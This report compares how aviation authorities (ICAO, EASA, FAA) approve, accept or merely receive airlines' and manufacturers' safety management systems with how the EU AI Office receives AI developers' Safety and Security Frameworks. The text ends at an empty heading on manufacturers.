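# Aviation authorities' acceptance of safety management systems and the EU AI Office's receipt of AI safety frameworks

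## What an aviation safety management system and an AI safety framework are

Airlines must write down how they manage the dangers of their work, and many developers of the largest AI models now do something similar for the European Union. An airline's document describes its safety management system (SMS), the arrangements by which it finds hazards, controls risks, checks the controls and trains its staff. An AI developer's document is called a Safety and Security Framework ("Framework"). This report examines whether an authority must approve such a document before the firm goes ahead.

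In much of aviation, the authority must make some form of decision on a safety management system. The EU AI Office receives a developer's AI safety framework but does not have to make a decision on it. Aviation authorities differ from one another, however, and use the same few words for quite different acts, so the contrast is less clear than it looks.

### One hazard through a safety management system

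The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) prescribes four components for a safety management system (SMS): safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. They are set out in an appendix to Annex 19, ICAO's volume of standards on safety management.

Suppose a regional airline flies turboprops with front and rear baggage holds. A loader notices that her shift has been putting bags in the rear hold when the load sheet assigns them to the front. The pilots use that sheet to work out the aircraft's balance, so the tail is heavier than they think, and the nose may rise too early on take-off.

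The airline's chief executive has already signed a safety policy that names the people accountable for safety, commits money to it, and promises not to punish staff who admit honest mistakes. Without that promise, the loader might well not report the mistake, because her own shift made it.

Her report then goes into risk management. *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances*, a text for designers and manufacturers from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident. That definition works for an airline too. The risk is the predicted probability and severity of the hazard's possible consequences. One stray suitcase hardly matters, but forty on a full flight might. The safety manager checks old load sheets and concludes that the mix-up happens mostly when the aircraft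 has under half an hour on the ground. She then introduces a control that requires the loader to count the bags in each hold and the dispatcher to compare the count with the load sheet before the doors close.

Assurance means checking that the control is used in practice. Three months later, an auditor from outside the ramp team inspects the holds of thirty departures and finds no count on six of them, all late in the evening, when one loader works alone. The control is in the manual but isn't always followed at night, so the case goes back to risk management. Promotion means training and communication. New loaders learn the count and the reason for it, and the airline tells the ramp staff what came of the report, because people who hear nothing back tend to stop reporting.

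Much of this system is not on paper. An inspector can see from the manual that a count is required, but has to go through the airline's audit records or watch the work on the ramp to find out about the six evening flights. EASA draws roughly this distinction between an audit, which establishes how far an organisation complies with its requirements, and an assessment, which evaluates the performance and maturity it has reached.

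*International Collaboration*, a web page of the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the sectors covered by ICAO's provisions on safety management systems. They include airlines, maintenance, air traffic services, aerodromes, flight training, and the design and production of aircraft, engines and propellers. ICAO's first such provisions date from 2001. From 26 November 2026, coverage will extend to certified heliports, certain operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and the approved maintenance organisations that serve those operators.

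### What a Framework contains, and where the likeness ends

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025; "the Code" from here on) sets out what a Framework has to contain. The developer describes in broad terms how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks. It specifies when in a model's life it will run quick tests, the criteria and risk tiers it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards required at each tier. It estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It also states who is responsible for what and how it will revise the Framework. A second document, the Model Report, applies the Framework to a particular model.

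In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely because many products and people depend on the same model. The current threshold for these models is 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training computation, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers of models above this threshold must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that their own models may pose.

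A signatory is a developer that has signed the Code and relies on it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 firms, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and adds that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it reaches fewer firms than the number of signatories suggests. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Meta, which had announced by July 2025 that it would not sign, has to show compliance some other way.

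Sources differ somewhat on what a developer gains by signing the Code. CSET describes it as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume that a developer who keeps to the Code complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues write more cautiously that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so on their wording, signing does not secure the AI Office's approval in advance.

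Much of this resembles the regional airline's safety management system. The developer allocates responsibility, judges risks and applies safeguards. Once a model is on the market, the developer reviews at least every 12 months whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the firm has followed it, which is close to what aviation calls assurance. The Code also has a measure on healthy risk culture, which covers part of what aviation calls promotion.

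Unlike a Framework, an SMS belongs to an organisation that holds or wants permission to operate. ICAO's manual for operations inspectors describes issuing air operator certificates as the way a State controls its airlines, so an authority that finds an SMS seriously deficient can withhold the certificate. A Framework governs models, and the EU does not license general-purpose models. The AI Office therefore has no licensing decision in which to include an opinion on the Framework. The developer also decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, as CSET points out, although it has to define that level before deciding to release the model.

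### The authorities

ICAO is a United Nations agency that sets standards for its 193 member States. The States write and enforce the rules for their own airlines, and ICAO does not certify operators.

In the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and national authorities share the work. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the basic law on the subject, established EASA and requires the agency and the national authorities to apply common rules, each within its own area. Under the rules collected in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2022), an airline answers to the authority designated by the member state where it has its principal place of business. Aircraft design firms answer directly to EASA.

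The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the US rules and employs the inspectors who apply them, but in 2024 it stopped formally accepting every operator's safety management system (SMS).

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It can enforce the AI Act's rules on new models from 2026 and on models already on the market from 2027, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) by SCL, a British society for technology law. The Office also chairs the taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code.

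### Five things an authority can do with the document

From the strongest to the weakest, an authority can:

1. Approve it. The authority commits itself to a formal finding that the document meets the rules, and the firm may not go ahead without that finding.
2. Accept it. The authority commits itself to having no objection, with or without a separate piece of paper.
3. Verify it within a wider certification. The authority commits itself on the organisation as a whole, and examines the document and the system behind it on the way to that decision.
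4. Take a declaration. The firm states on its own responsibility that it complies, and the authority commits itself to no finding beforehand, though it may check later.
5. Receive it. The authority commits itself to nothing and simply has a copy.

The order reflects how much responsibility the authority takes for the document, which is a poor guide to how thoroughly anyone checks. Verification within certification comes third, yet it can be the most searching of the five because the authority examines the operation as well as the manual. European rules, as quoted in the workshop slides *Certification and Oversight* (2014), oblige the authority to verify an organisation's compliance when it first applies for a certificate. The British version of the accompanying guidance, the UK CAA's *AMC1 ARO.GEN.310(a) Initial certification procedure*, lists the steps for an airline. The authority should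 assess the management system, review the operations manual, audit the premises, and either require demonstration flights or inspect in flight at the earliest opportunity.

A declaration moves the authority's check from before the activity starts to after it starts. Under the UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.300 Oversight*, the regulator must verify compliance before it issues a certificate, whereas for organisations that have submitted a declaration, it must verify their continued compliance.

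The AI Office's role is to receive Frameworks. Signatories give it unredacted access to their Framework within five business days of the Framework "being confirmed", which is done by the signatory, not the AI Office.

Several steps can apply to one organisation at once. Under the training-school rules in EASA's *ORA.GEN.105 Competent authority*, a school needs the authority's formal approval before making certain changes. It manages all other changes itself and notifies the authority, following a procedure that the authority approved earlier. In aviation, a change that requires only notification may therefore still depend on an earlier approval.

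### "Accept" and "approve" in three vocabularies

Agencies differ in what they mean by "approve" and "accept". ICAO defines both terms in guidance attached to its *Annex 6* (2018), the annex on operating aircraft. To approve something, a State must actively find that it complies and show this by a signature, a certificate or some other formal act. A State may accept a document just by not rejecting it, usually within a defined period.

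ICAO's guidance says that a State should carry out a technical safety evaluation before it approves or accepts anything. A qualified person should do the evaluation by a written, standardised method, with a practical demonstration where safety requires one. Even when a State accepts a document by staying silent, someone should have read it first, so acceptance should involve more than receipt. Since this is guidance and not a standard, a State can fall short of it without breaching Annex 6.

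The FAA distinguishes between things that must be "accepted by" it and things that need only be "acceptable to" it. It drew this distinction in the notice *Meaning of the Terms "Acceptable to" and "Accepted by"* (2017), where it conceded that its guidance material had used the terms inconsistently and caused confusion. It later added the distinction to its inspectors' handbook, in the chapter *General Technical Administrative* (2020). If a rule requires that something be "accepted by" the FAA, the firm must submit it for review before use, and acceptance means that it meets the agency's criteria. The FAA says the phrase does not simply mean receipt, unless the context clearly provides otherwise. If a rule requires only that something be "acceptable to" the FAA, the agency does not normally assess it before use, but the firm must be able to point to a standard or a sound published practice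 if an inspector challenges it. In the FAA's example, it is acceptable for a mechanic to tighten bolts with a calibrated torque wrench but not by feel, and inspectors do not normally rule on either method in advance.

ICAO uses nearly the same phrase, "acceptable to the State", in Annex 6, but takes it to mean that the State has specifically reviewed the matter and at least accepted it. A requirement that an SMS be "acceptable" to the authority could therefore mean a review beforehand in ICAO's usage, but normally would not in the FAA's.

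Even in the FAA's handbook, silence from the agency is ambiguous. An inspector can accept a proposal by taking no action, which indicates that the agency does not object. But in the same chapter, the FAA warns inspectors that an operator who hears nothing may wrongly assume the agency has tacitly accepted its submission, and tells them to give notice of significant events in writing.

In 2009, EASA, the FAA, ICAO and Canada's aviation authority founded a collaboration group on safety management. The group's work includes aligning terminology, but according to the FAA, it has no authority over its members.

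EASA's definitions for design and production have no entry for "acceptance". They define a "certificate" as any approval, licence, authorisation, attestation or other document that results from certification and attests compliance, so an approval is one kind of certificate. For an SMS in Europe, the things to look for are the certificate and the checks the authority had to make before issuing it.

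## Judgement before operation: the ICAO standard and the European aviation rules

People who want an authority to judge a safety management system (SMS) before operations begin usually treat permission to operate as confirmation that the SMS, among other things, is adequate. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), its guidance for governments and firms, describes licences and certificates as part of the State's strategy for controlling safety risk. They assure the State that an airline or repair shop has reached the standard it needs to operate safely. The State can't have that assurance unless someone has examined the company first. It is also much easier to withhold a certificate from a company that hasn't started operating than to ground an airline that is already flying.

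Authorities also have reason to examine an SMS before certification because they may rely on it afterwards. ICAO wants States to let firms with an SMS resolve certain safety problems internally, provided the authority is satisfied with the result. The regional airline that found six evening departures without a bag count could then change its roster without waiting for an inspector to order it. If the authority has never examined the airline's SMS, it has only the airline's word that the system works.

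Foreign authorities also rely on the examination, because international flights land in countries whose inspectors had no part in certifying the airline, and Annex 19 doesn't require those countries to oversee an SMS that is another State's responsibility. ICAO concedes in the manual that this could work more smoothly. Many firms hold approvals from several States, each of which interprets the requirements differently, and the introduction of SMS has made things worse for firms whose approvals other States don't recognise. ICAO proposes harmonising the requirements and encouraging States to accept one another's findings, but doesn't suggest dropping the examination.

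According to a note in Annex 19, no provision is intended to transfer the airline's responsibilities to the State. The authority is responsible for having checked the airline's safety management system, but the airline remains responsible for managing safety.

### Which State has to be satisfied

ICAO's Council adopted the first edition of Annex 19 in February 2013. According to ICAO's *Standards and Recommended Practices*, that edition mostly brought together safety management provisions from six other annexes. The latest wording is in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), a letter to member States with the amended text attached. Under that text, the SMS of nearly every kind of organisation that must have one "shall be made acceptable to" a particular State.

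| Organisation that must have an SMS | State to which the SMS must be acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Airlines and helicopter operators on international commercial services | The State where the operator has its principal place of business |
| Certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights (from 26 November 2026) | The State where the operator has its principal place of business |
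| Approved training organisations whose work exposes them to the risks of operating aircraft | The State or States that approve the organisation |
| Approved maintenance organisations serving the operators above | The State or States that approve the organisation |
| Designers of aircraft, engines or propellers | The State with jurisdiction over the designer |
| Manufacturers of aircraft, engines or propellers | The State with jurisdiction over the firm responsible for final assembly |
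| Air traffic service providers | The State that designates the provider |
| Certified aerodromes, and certified heliports from 26 November 2026 | The State that certifies the site |

ICAO makes an exception for private flying, so it does not insist on one procedure for everyone with an SMS. A company that flies its own executives abroad in a business jet must have an SMS that meets criteria set by the State where the aircraft is registered, but the paragraph containing this requirement omits the wording about acceptability. ICAO's manual lets the State set those criteria by referring to an industry code of practice that it recognises, and suggests that the State might delegate the monitoring to a third party. The manual still refers to the State "determining the acceptability" of such a system, so the difference may be smaller in practice than the wording implies.

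The formula doesn't specify what the State must do to find an SMS acceptable, or when. Under ICAO's general guidance, "acceptable to the State" means at least a specific review. The timing comes from an appendix on State oversight, which requires States to have documented procedures to ensure that organisations meet the established requirements before they exercise the privileges of a certificate. An SMS is one of those requirements, so the State must review it before the organisation exercises those privileges.

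This reading rests on the two provisions together, and it isn't certain, because Annex 19 also requires the State to ensure that each provider develops a plan for implementing its SMS. A provider with a finished system wouldn't need such a plan, so ICAO evidently expects some systems to be incomplete when the authority first looks at them.

[To check before publication: the European rules below, and the phase lengths in the manual's third edition, are from the author's own knowledge and not from the supplied pages.]

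### How the standard reaches an airline

Annex 19 binds only States, so an airline can't breach it. ICAO defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for safety or regularity, and to which States "will conform" under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Each State turns the standard into duties for its own airlines through national law. ICAO adds that a State needs staff, facilities and working enforcement to comply, as well as a regulation.

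A State that doesn't comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38 of the Convention. ICAO therefore describes standards as binding a State only to the extent that it has not notified a difference. It sorts differences into three categories: the State's rule is stricter than the standard, it reaches the same objective by other means, or it is less protective or missing. A State that replaced its own review of an SMS with the airline's declaration would have to decide whether the difference belonged in the second or third category.

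ICAO passes the notified differences on to other States, but they are an incomplete guide to what countries do. ICAO's Assembly and Council have repeatedly found that notifications are late or out of date.

### What Amendment 2 changes

The Council adopted Amendment 2 on 23 June 2025, and it applies from 26 November 2026. States have until 26 October 2026 to notify differences. The amendment extends SMS to heliports and remotely piloted aircraft. ICAO now also recommends that States periodically consider extending SMS to other sectors, such as ground handling.

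The acceptability requirement predates the amendment, which moves it from a list of general provisions into its own section. The task list attached to the letter matters more for firms that already have an SMS, because it calls for States to require providers to update their systems "to make them acceptable to the State" under the amended national rules. Providers therefore cannot rely indefinitely on an earlier acceptance, although ICAO does not specify whether the State must issue a new decision. ICAO expects the updates to take providers one to two years.

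ICAO's rules on periodic assessment have also become stricter. Until now, ICAO only recommended that States review the safety performance of individual providers. According to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of slides for a regional meeting in Cairo, States must now have mechanisms to assess each provider's SMS periodically and to monitor its safety performance.

The amendment reduces the State's control in one respect. ICAO previously recommended that a provider's safety indicators and targets be acceptable to the State. An indicator might be the number of loading errors per thousand departures, and a target the level the airline wants to reach. Under the amendment, States should instead ensure that providers take account of national safety measurement where appropriate. The safety management system as a whole must still be acceptable to the State.

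### Accepting a system that is still being built

ICAO's manual explains how a firm can build an acceptable SMS. The firm begins with a gap analysis, comparing what it already does with what the State requires. Most firms find that they already have part of an SMS but don't call it one. The turboprop airline may have a reporting form and an audit programme but no method for ranking risks.

The implementation plan then sets out how and by when the firm will fill the gaps, and who is responsible. Some steps have to come before others. In the manual's example, a firm needs a reporting system before it can build a system to analyse the reports. ICAO tells firms to include the State's acceptance in the plan as a separate task and to involve the authority early. It warns both firms and authorities that an effective SMS may take several years.

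The third edition of the manual, published in 2013, divided this work into four phases. The first covered the accountable executive, the gap analysis and the implementation plan. The second covered the safety policy, responsibilities and documentation. The third covered risk management, and the fourth covered more mature forms of assurance and improvement. ICAO suggested roughly 12 months for each of the first two phases and 18 for each of the others, or five years in all. *SMS Gap Analysis Checklist and Guidance on SMS Implementation Plan* (2019), an advisory circular, still presented four phases as an example after the manual's next edition had come out.

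According to slides from ICAO's training course on SMS, phasing is meant to provide a manageable series of steps, keep the workload manageable and pre-empt a "ticking boxes" exercise. A firm that has to produce a complete system by a single date has a strong incentive to buy a ready-made manual and put its own name on it.

The fourth edition replaces the fixed scheme with a remark that implementation generally takes three or four stages. This fits the edition's stated aim of being less prescriptive and letting each organisation tailor its system. States may still impose phases, and the manual describes timelines and milestones as one way to ensure that an SMS is acceptable. *SMS acceptance, monitoring and supervision* (Méndez, 2019), a set of slides from an ICAO regional office, also bases its advice to authorities on a phased approach.

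ICAO planned a fifth edition of its *Safety Management Manual (Doc 9859)* for the last quarter of 2025. It seems to be late, because the manual's web page still listed the fourth edition in July 2026. States are therefore preparing for Amendment 2 with a manual written for the previous version of the annex.

Phasing weakens the claim that the authority judges the system first, because an authority that accepts a plan and the first stage has judged only an intention and some early work. The manual also lets the State accept indicators later, since a newly certified airline rarely has enough data to choose good ones. The State may leave the targets until the airline has monitored the indicators long enough to know its normal level.

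### An airline applies for a European certificate

In the EU, the aviation authority judges the SMS as part of a certification procedure. Regulation (EU) No 965/2012 on air operations puts operators' duties in one part, with codes beginning ORO, and authorities' duties in another, with codes beginning ARO. Suppose the turboprop airline is still a company with two leased aircraft and no certificate.

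The airline first has to build the management system required by ORO.GEN.200. The rule covers ICAO's four components and adds a function that monitors whether the airline complies with the rules. Its findings go to the accountable manager, the executive who answers for the whole system. The system has to match the airline's size and the nature and complexity of its work. In its guidance, EASA normally treats an operator with more than 20 full-time staff in the regulated activity as complex, and expects it to have a safety manager and a safety review board. A smaller operator may manage its risks with hazard checklists.

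The airline then submits its application, which should reach the authority at least 90 days before the intended start of operations. The operations manual may follow later, but no later than 60 days before that start. The airline describes its management system, names the managers responsible for areas such as flight operations and crew training, and states that it has checked its own documents and found them compliant.

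That last statement is a small declaration of compliance, and under ARO.GEN.310 the authority may take it into account. But the same rule obliges the authority to verify compliance itself, through the assessment, audit and flight checks described earlier. For the SMS, these checks are useful mainly because inspectors can question staff. An inspector can ask a loader what she would do if the bags didn't match the load sheet, and compare her answer with the manual.

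If the authority finds a gap, it tells the airline in writing what to correct and withholds the certificate. Once satisfied, it must issue the certificate, which has no expiry date. The decision covers the airline as a whole, and the airline receives no separate document for its SMS. A serious fault in the SMS can therefore stop the whole airline from flying, which gives the authority a good deal of leverage. However, it also means there is no formal finding about the SMS alone that anyone can cite later.

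After certifying an airline, the authority keeps some control over its safety management system. Under ORO.GEN.130, the airline needs prior approval to change its lines of accountability or its safety policy. The airline manages many smaller changes itself, as training schools do.

Later inspections produce findings at two levels. A level 1 finding is a significant non-compliance that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight, and the authority must immediately prohibit or limit the activity. A level 2 finding is a non-compliance that could lower safety, and the airline initially gets up to three months to correct it. The authority normally completes a cycle of audits and inspections every 24 months. It may extend the cycle to 36 months if the airline meets certain conditions, including having shown that it identifies hazards and manages risks effectively, which is the purpose of an SMS.

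### What an inspector can see on day one

EASA publishes a *Management System Assessment Tool* that rates each part of a management system as present, suitable, operating or effective. The scale comes from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group. Suppose the airline had foreseen its loading problem and written the bag count into the manual before its first flight.

| Level | What the inspector looks for in the bag count | When the airline can show it |
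| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | The manual describes the count and the comparison with the load sheet | Before certification |
| Suitable | The count fits this airline's aircraft, turnaround times and staffing | Before certification, from documents and interviews |
| Operating | Loaders and dispatchers do the count and keep records of it | Partly on demonstration flights, otherwise once services begin |
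| Effective | Loading errors are rare, and the airline notices and corrects lapses | After months of operation |

An authority can therefore ask a new applicant for the first two levels and limited evidence of the third. It can't ask for the fourth, because an airline that has never flown has no record of catching its own mistakes. The authority couldn't have seen the six evening departures without a count at certification, because they depended on a late shift that didn't yet exist.

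Because of this limit, a certificate is evidence that the airline had a sensible system and people who understood it, but not that such systems reduce accidents. Supporters of prior judgement can fairly reply that a sensible system is worth requiring anyway, and that the surveillance cycle exists to examine the rest. Their case is strongest for faults that show on paper, such as a safety manager with no access to the chief executive, or a control that needs two loaders on a shift that has one.

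### Firms that were already operating

When the EU extended full SMS requirements to maintenance, design and production, thousands of approved firms were already operating. The EU gave them time to comply rather than holding them to the rule for newcomers, which would have stopped their work until an authority had examined each new system.

The new requirements applied to maintenance organisations under Part-145 from 2 December 2022, and firms with an existing approval had until 2 December 2024 to correct any shortfall. For design and production organisations under Part-21, the corresponding dates were 7 March 2023 and 7 March 2025. (Manufacturers in the United States have until 2027.) During the two-year European transition, an authority could record a finding that a firm's SMS was incomplete, and the firm could keep working while it corrected the problem. If the finding was still open after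 the deadline, the authority had to revoke, limit or suspend the approval.

So the EU did let firms operate for a limited time before anyone had judged their SMS. But each firm already held an approval, and its authority had been inspecting it under the older rules. The grace period also had an end date, with a penalty attached.

### Departing from the published method

European rules are often general, and EASA publishes non-binding "acceptable means of compliance" that show one way of meeting them. For example, ORO.GEN.200 doesn't mention a safety review board, but EASA's published method for complex operators does.

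If the airline wants its monthly management meeting to do the board's work, it must propose this to the authority as an alternative to EASA's method, known as an alternative means of compliance. Under ORO.GEN.120, it must send a full description of the alternative, with any changes to its manuals and an explanation of how it still meets the rule. The authority studies the documents and inspects the airline if it thinks that necessary. The airline may not use the alternative until the authority approves it, and the authority then informs EASA.

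An operator that only has to declare its activity, such as a company flying its own complex business jet non-commercially in the EU, must have a management system under the same ORO.GEN.200 as the airline. But it declares that it complies, sends the authority a list of the alternative means of compliance it intends to use, and may start flying without waiting for the authority to approve either.

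## The American rules: from FAA acceptance to operators' own declarations

The United States began close to the European position, then moved away from it for some firms. In 2015 the FAA required airlines to submit a plan for their SMS, and then to have a system that the agency found acceptable. In 2024 it extended the requirement to roughly 2,500 smaller operators, and those already in business only have to sign a statement that they comply. It also dropped a proposal to make the changes airlines had to make to their existing systems subject to its acceptance.

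Both rules are in Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The same title regulates airlines under Part 121, commuter and charter operators under Part 135, and designers and manufacturers under Part 21. Section 91.147 covers short sightseeing flights that begin and end at the same airport.

### The 2015 rule

In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to issue a final rule by July 2012 requiring every Part 121 airline to have an SMS. The agency published the rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*, in January 2015. It gave each airline six months to submit an implementation plan and three years to put the system in place. The plan was meant to show that the airline would finish on time.

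The dates are in the old section 5.1, which survives in LegalFix's *§ 5.1*, an online reprint. Airlines owed their plans by 9 September 2015, and the FAA had until 9 March 2016 to approve them. By 9 March 2018 each airline needed an SMS that met the rule and was "acceptable to the Administrator", meaning the head of the FAA. (The rule as first printed gave 8 January 2018, which the FAA corrected within a week.)

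When the FAA says something must be "acceptable to" it, this usually means that the agency doesn't have to review it before use. The agency nonetheless prepared its offices to review airlines' safety management systems. Its web page *SMS for 121 Operators* lists guidance on approving plans, validating systems, accepting them and overseeing them afterwards. Acceptance therefore depended on the FAA's procedures as much as on the wording of the regulation. The agency later reported that every Part 121 airline had met the requirement by 2018.

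The FAA counted only 90 Part 121 airlines in January 2012, and a third of them had ten aircraft or fewer. Several airlines and trade associations still doubted that the agency could handle 90 plans or review them consistently. FedEx suggested that the FAA should approve plans within three months or simply accept them.

Some airlines had already built an SMS in a voluntary pilot project, and the FAA had validated several of these systems. Delta and others asked for credit for this work. The agency refused to exempt them and told them to compare their systems with the new rule, plan how to fill any gaps and submit the plan. It also refused credit for commercial audit schemes because it had never reviewed or accepted them. The FAA's earlier validation could save an airline some work, but it didn't count as compliance with the new rule.

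### What the FAA proposed in 2023 and dropped in 2024

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX led Congress to order an SMS rule for manufacturers in December 2020. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, had also been recommending SMS for smaller passenger operators. In its list of priorities for 2021 to 2023, the NTSB asked the FAA to require such systems and to verify that they were effective.

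The FAA published its proposal in January 2023 and received 186 comments. Under the proposal, existing airlines would have had 12 months to revise their systems to meet some new requirements and submit the revisions for FAA acceptance. The final rule, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), was published on 26 April 2024 and took effect on 28 May. It dropped the requirement for FAA acceptance but kept the 12-month deadline, so airlines had to revise their systems by 28 May 2025.

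The revisions were fairly small. Airlines had to add a code of ethics making safety the organisation's highest priority, and to promise employees that they could report hazards without reprisal. They also had to tell other firms about hazards those firms could address. If the turboprop airline were American and a contractor loaded its bags, the airline would have to tell the contractor about the mix-up between the holds. The contractor would have to investigate only if Part 5 applied to it too.

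The FAA therefore gave up less for existing airlines than the change of wording suggests, because it had already found their systems acceptable and declined only to judge the additions in advance. But the change wasn't limited to the additions. According to the FAA's summary sheet, *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024), existing airlines don't need acceptance for their revisions or for the SMS itself.

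The FAA gave three reasons for the decision. Airlines must already provide, on request, all the information needed to show that their SMS complies, so the FAA considered a separate submission unnecessary. Its inspectors could check the new elements with their existing oversight methods. It also wanted to treat existing airlines like new applicants and charter operators, neither of which would need formal acceptance. Consistency alone does not explain the decision, because the FAA could also have treated them all alike by formally accepting every operator's SMS.

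Inspection on request may also better protect confidentiality, though the FAA did not give this as a reason for dropping acceptance. A federal statute protects SMS information that firms submit voluntarily from release under the Freedom of Information Act. When commenters asked about the new hazard notices, the agency replied that this protection does not cover mandatory reports, although it would still redact trade secrets. If the FAA had required firms to submit SMS revisions, the statute might not have protected those either.

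### Who submits what

| Firm | What it must do | What the FAA does | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing airlines | Revise the SMS; no submission for acceptance | Checks the revisions through existing oversight | 28 May 2025 |
| Existing charter and air-tour operators | Build an SMS and submit a declaration of compliance | Records the declaration and checks the SMS in routine surveillance | 28 May 2027 |
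| New airline, charter and air-tour applicants | Have an SMS that meets Part 5; no declaration | Assesses the SMS while deciding on the application | Before the FAA grants the certificate or authorisation |
| Existing manufacturers covered by the rule | Submit an implementation plan, then build the SMS | Reviews the plan for approval; can inspect the SMS | Plan by 28 November 2024, SMS by 28 May 2027 |
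| New applicants for a production certificate covered by the rule | Submit an implementation plan, then build the SMS | Needs the plan in hand before it issues the certificate; reviews it for approval | SMS within 36 months of submitting the plan |

New operators face a check much like the European one. The FAA had proposed that they submit a "statement of compliance", but decided this added nothing, because the agency would assess their SMS as part of the application anyway. A charter company applying for a certificate today therefore has to satisfy inspectors about its SMS before it can fly, unlike one that already held a certificate when the rule took effect.

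The deadline is less clear for applicants who were partway through certification on 28 May 2024. Section 5.9 groups them with new applicants and gives them no extra time. But the FAA promised them 36 months in the rule's preamble and repeated this in its *Part 5 FAQ* (2025), which tells charter and air-tour applicants who applied before 28 May 2024 to submit a declaration by 28 May 2027. The agency seems to be treating them as existing operators in practice.

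The codified rule still contained the 2027 deadline for existing operators on 9 February 2026, when another online reprint, CustomsMobile's *§ 5.9*, was last checked for updates.

### The declaration of compliance

The FAA describes the declaration as a legal document. It contains the operator's name, address and any certificate number, and a statement that the operator has developed and implemented an SMS that meets Part 5. The accountable executive or another senior manager signs it. The operator doesn't have to describe the system or attach its manual.

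The local FAA office enters the declaration in a database and adds questions about the SMS to the inspectors' checklists. Later, the inspectors ask for the operator's SMS procedures, read them and carry out surveillance. The FAA warns operators that this request may be its first contact with them about their SMS. It also says inspectors will not review the system before the operator implements it.

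An operator has to finish its safety management system before signing the declaration. At a webinar reported by the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2024), the consultant Amanda Ferraro warned operators against filing the form before putting the processes in place. She said that by signing, they certify that they already comply. A premature declaration would be false even if the operator complied by the time an inspector arrived.

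The declaration gives a named executive a reason to find out whether the system exists, but it gives the FAA very little information about how well the system works. All the declarations will contain the same statement, so the agency can't use them to decide which operators to inspect first.

Whether the FAA would learn much more from a check in advance depends on the operator. In its preamble, the FAA imagines an air-tour company with two helicopters and four pilots. Its safety policy is a single page on the office wall, signed by the owner, and it keeps its records in a notebook. A pilot reports an unmarked power line across a canyon on the tour route. The company phones the power company, learns that nobody knows when the markers will arrive, and decides that the risk is unacceptable. It changes the route, warns the other pilots by memo and later checks that they are following the new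 path.

An inspector who visited this company before the pilot's report would have found a page on the wall and perhaps an empty notebook. The visit could still have been useful if the page was missing or no one knew where to report a hazard. But as with a new European airline, evidence that the system works comes only with operations, and a company this small has little else to examine. At a larger charter company, an inspector could also examine how managers divide responsibility and who audits whom. The rule for existing operators does not distinguish between small and large companies, except that it excuses one-person operations from provisions that make no sense for them, such as confidential reporting.

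For charter operators that fly abroad, the FAA's rule is also in some tension with Annex 19, which requires the State to find an SMS acceptable. The FAA says the rule brings the United States closer to Annex 19, and it does in that far more operators now need an SMS. An inspector's later visit might count as the State's review, but until then the operator flies on the basis of its own declaration.

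### The objection that nobody would look first

The strongest complaints about the declaration came from operators and their associations, who might have been expected to welcome less supervision. The Experimental Aircraft Association, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the air-ambulance operator LifeFlight of Maine and two other trade bodies asked for staged implementation instead of a single deadline. They pointed out that an operator would have no chance to consult the FAA before the agency began overseeing its SMS, and might unknowingly break the rule. Staged implementation would also give inspectors time to learn how to judge these systems.

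Part 5 sets out what an SMS must achieve and leaves the method to the operator, so the air-tour company can use its notebook. The same freedom makes it hard for an inexperienced operator to know whether its own version is enough. In a related criticism of the proposal, the NTSB wanted explicit examples of methods for operators of different sizes, partly because inspectors would need them to evaluate compliance.

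The FAA declined to introduce stages. It extended the deadline for charter and air-tour operators from 24 months to 36, which it said would help with the lack of consultation, and added that operators could still contact it for help. It also pointed to its advisory circular, which includes worked examples for small operators, and to the experience it and the industry had gained since 2015. The extra year gives operators more time to read the guidance, but it doesn't show whether they have understood it. ICAO, by contrast, wants firms to involve the authority early.

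Other commenters, including NBAA and the safety auditing company WYVERN, suggested that operators could get this reassurance from third parties if the FAA approved consultants to work on its behalf or approved vendors' SMS services in advance. The FAA refused both. A firm may hire a contractor to design its SMS and run parts of it, but the accountable executive's duties must stay inside the firm, which remains fully responsible for complying. Buying a well-known product does not protect an operator if an inspector later finds its system inadequate.

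Many objections concerned the FAA's own capacity. Commenters described staffing in its district offices as critically low and complained of poorly trained inspectors who interpreted the same guidance differently. The agency answered that it was training inspectors to validate safety management systems during normal surveillance and had updated their guidance. It gave no figures for the staff it would need.

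The FAA never gave workload as its reason for choosing declarations, though it had far more operators to cover than the 90 airlines of the earlier exercise. NBAA puts the newly covered operators at almost 1,850 charter companies and more than 700 air-tour providers, or about 28 times as many. Declarations save the agency less work than they appear to, because inspectors still have to examine each system at some point. They do let the FAA choose when to inspect, because operators can keep working while they wait. But an inadequate SMS may go unnoticed until the first inspection, and section 5.9 sets no date for it.

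### Manufacturers: approval of a plan, receipt before a certificate

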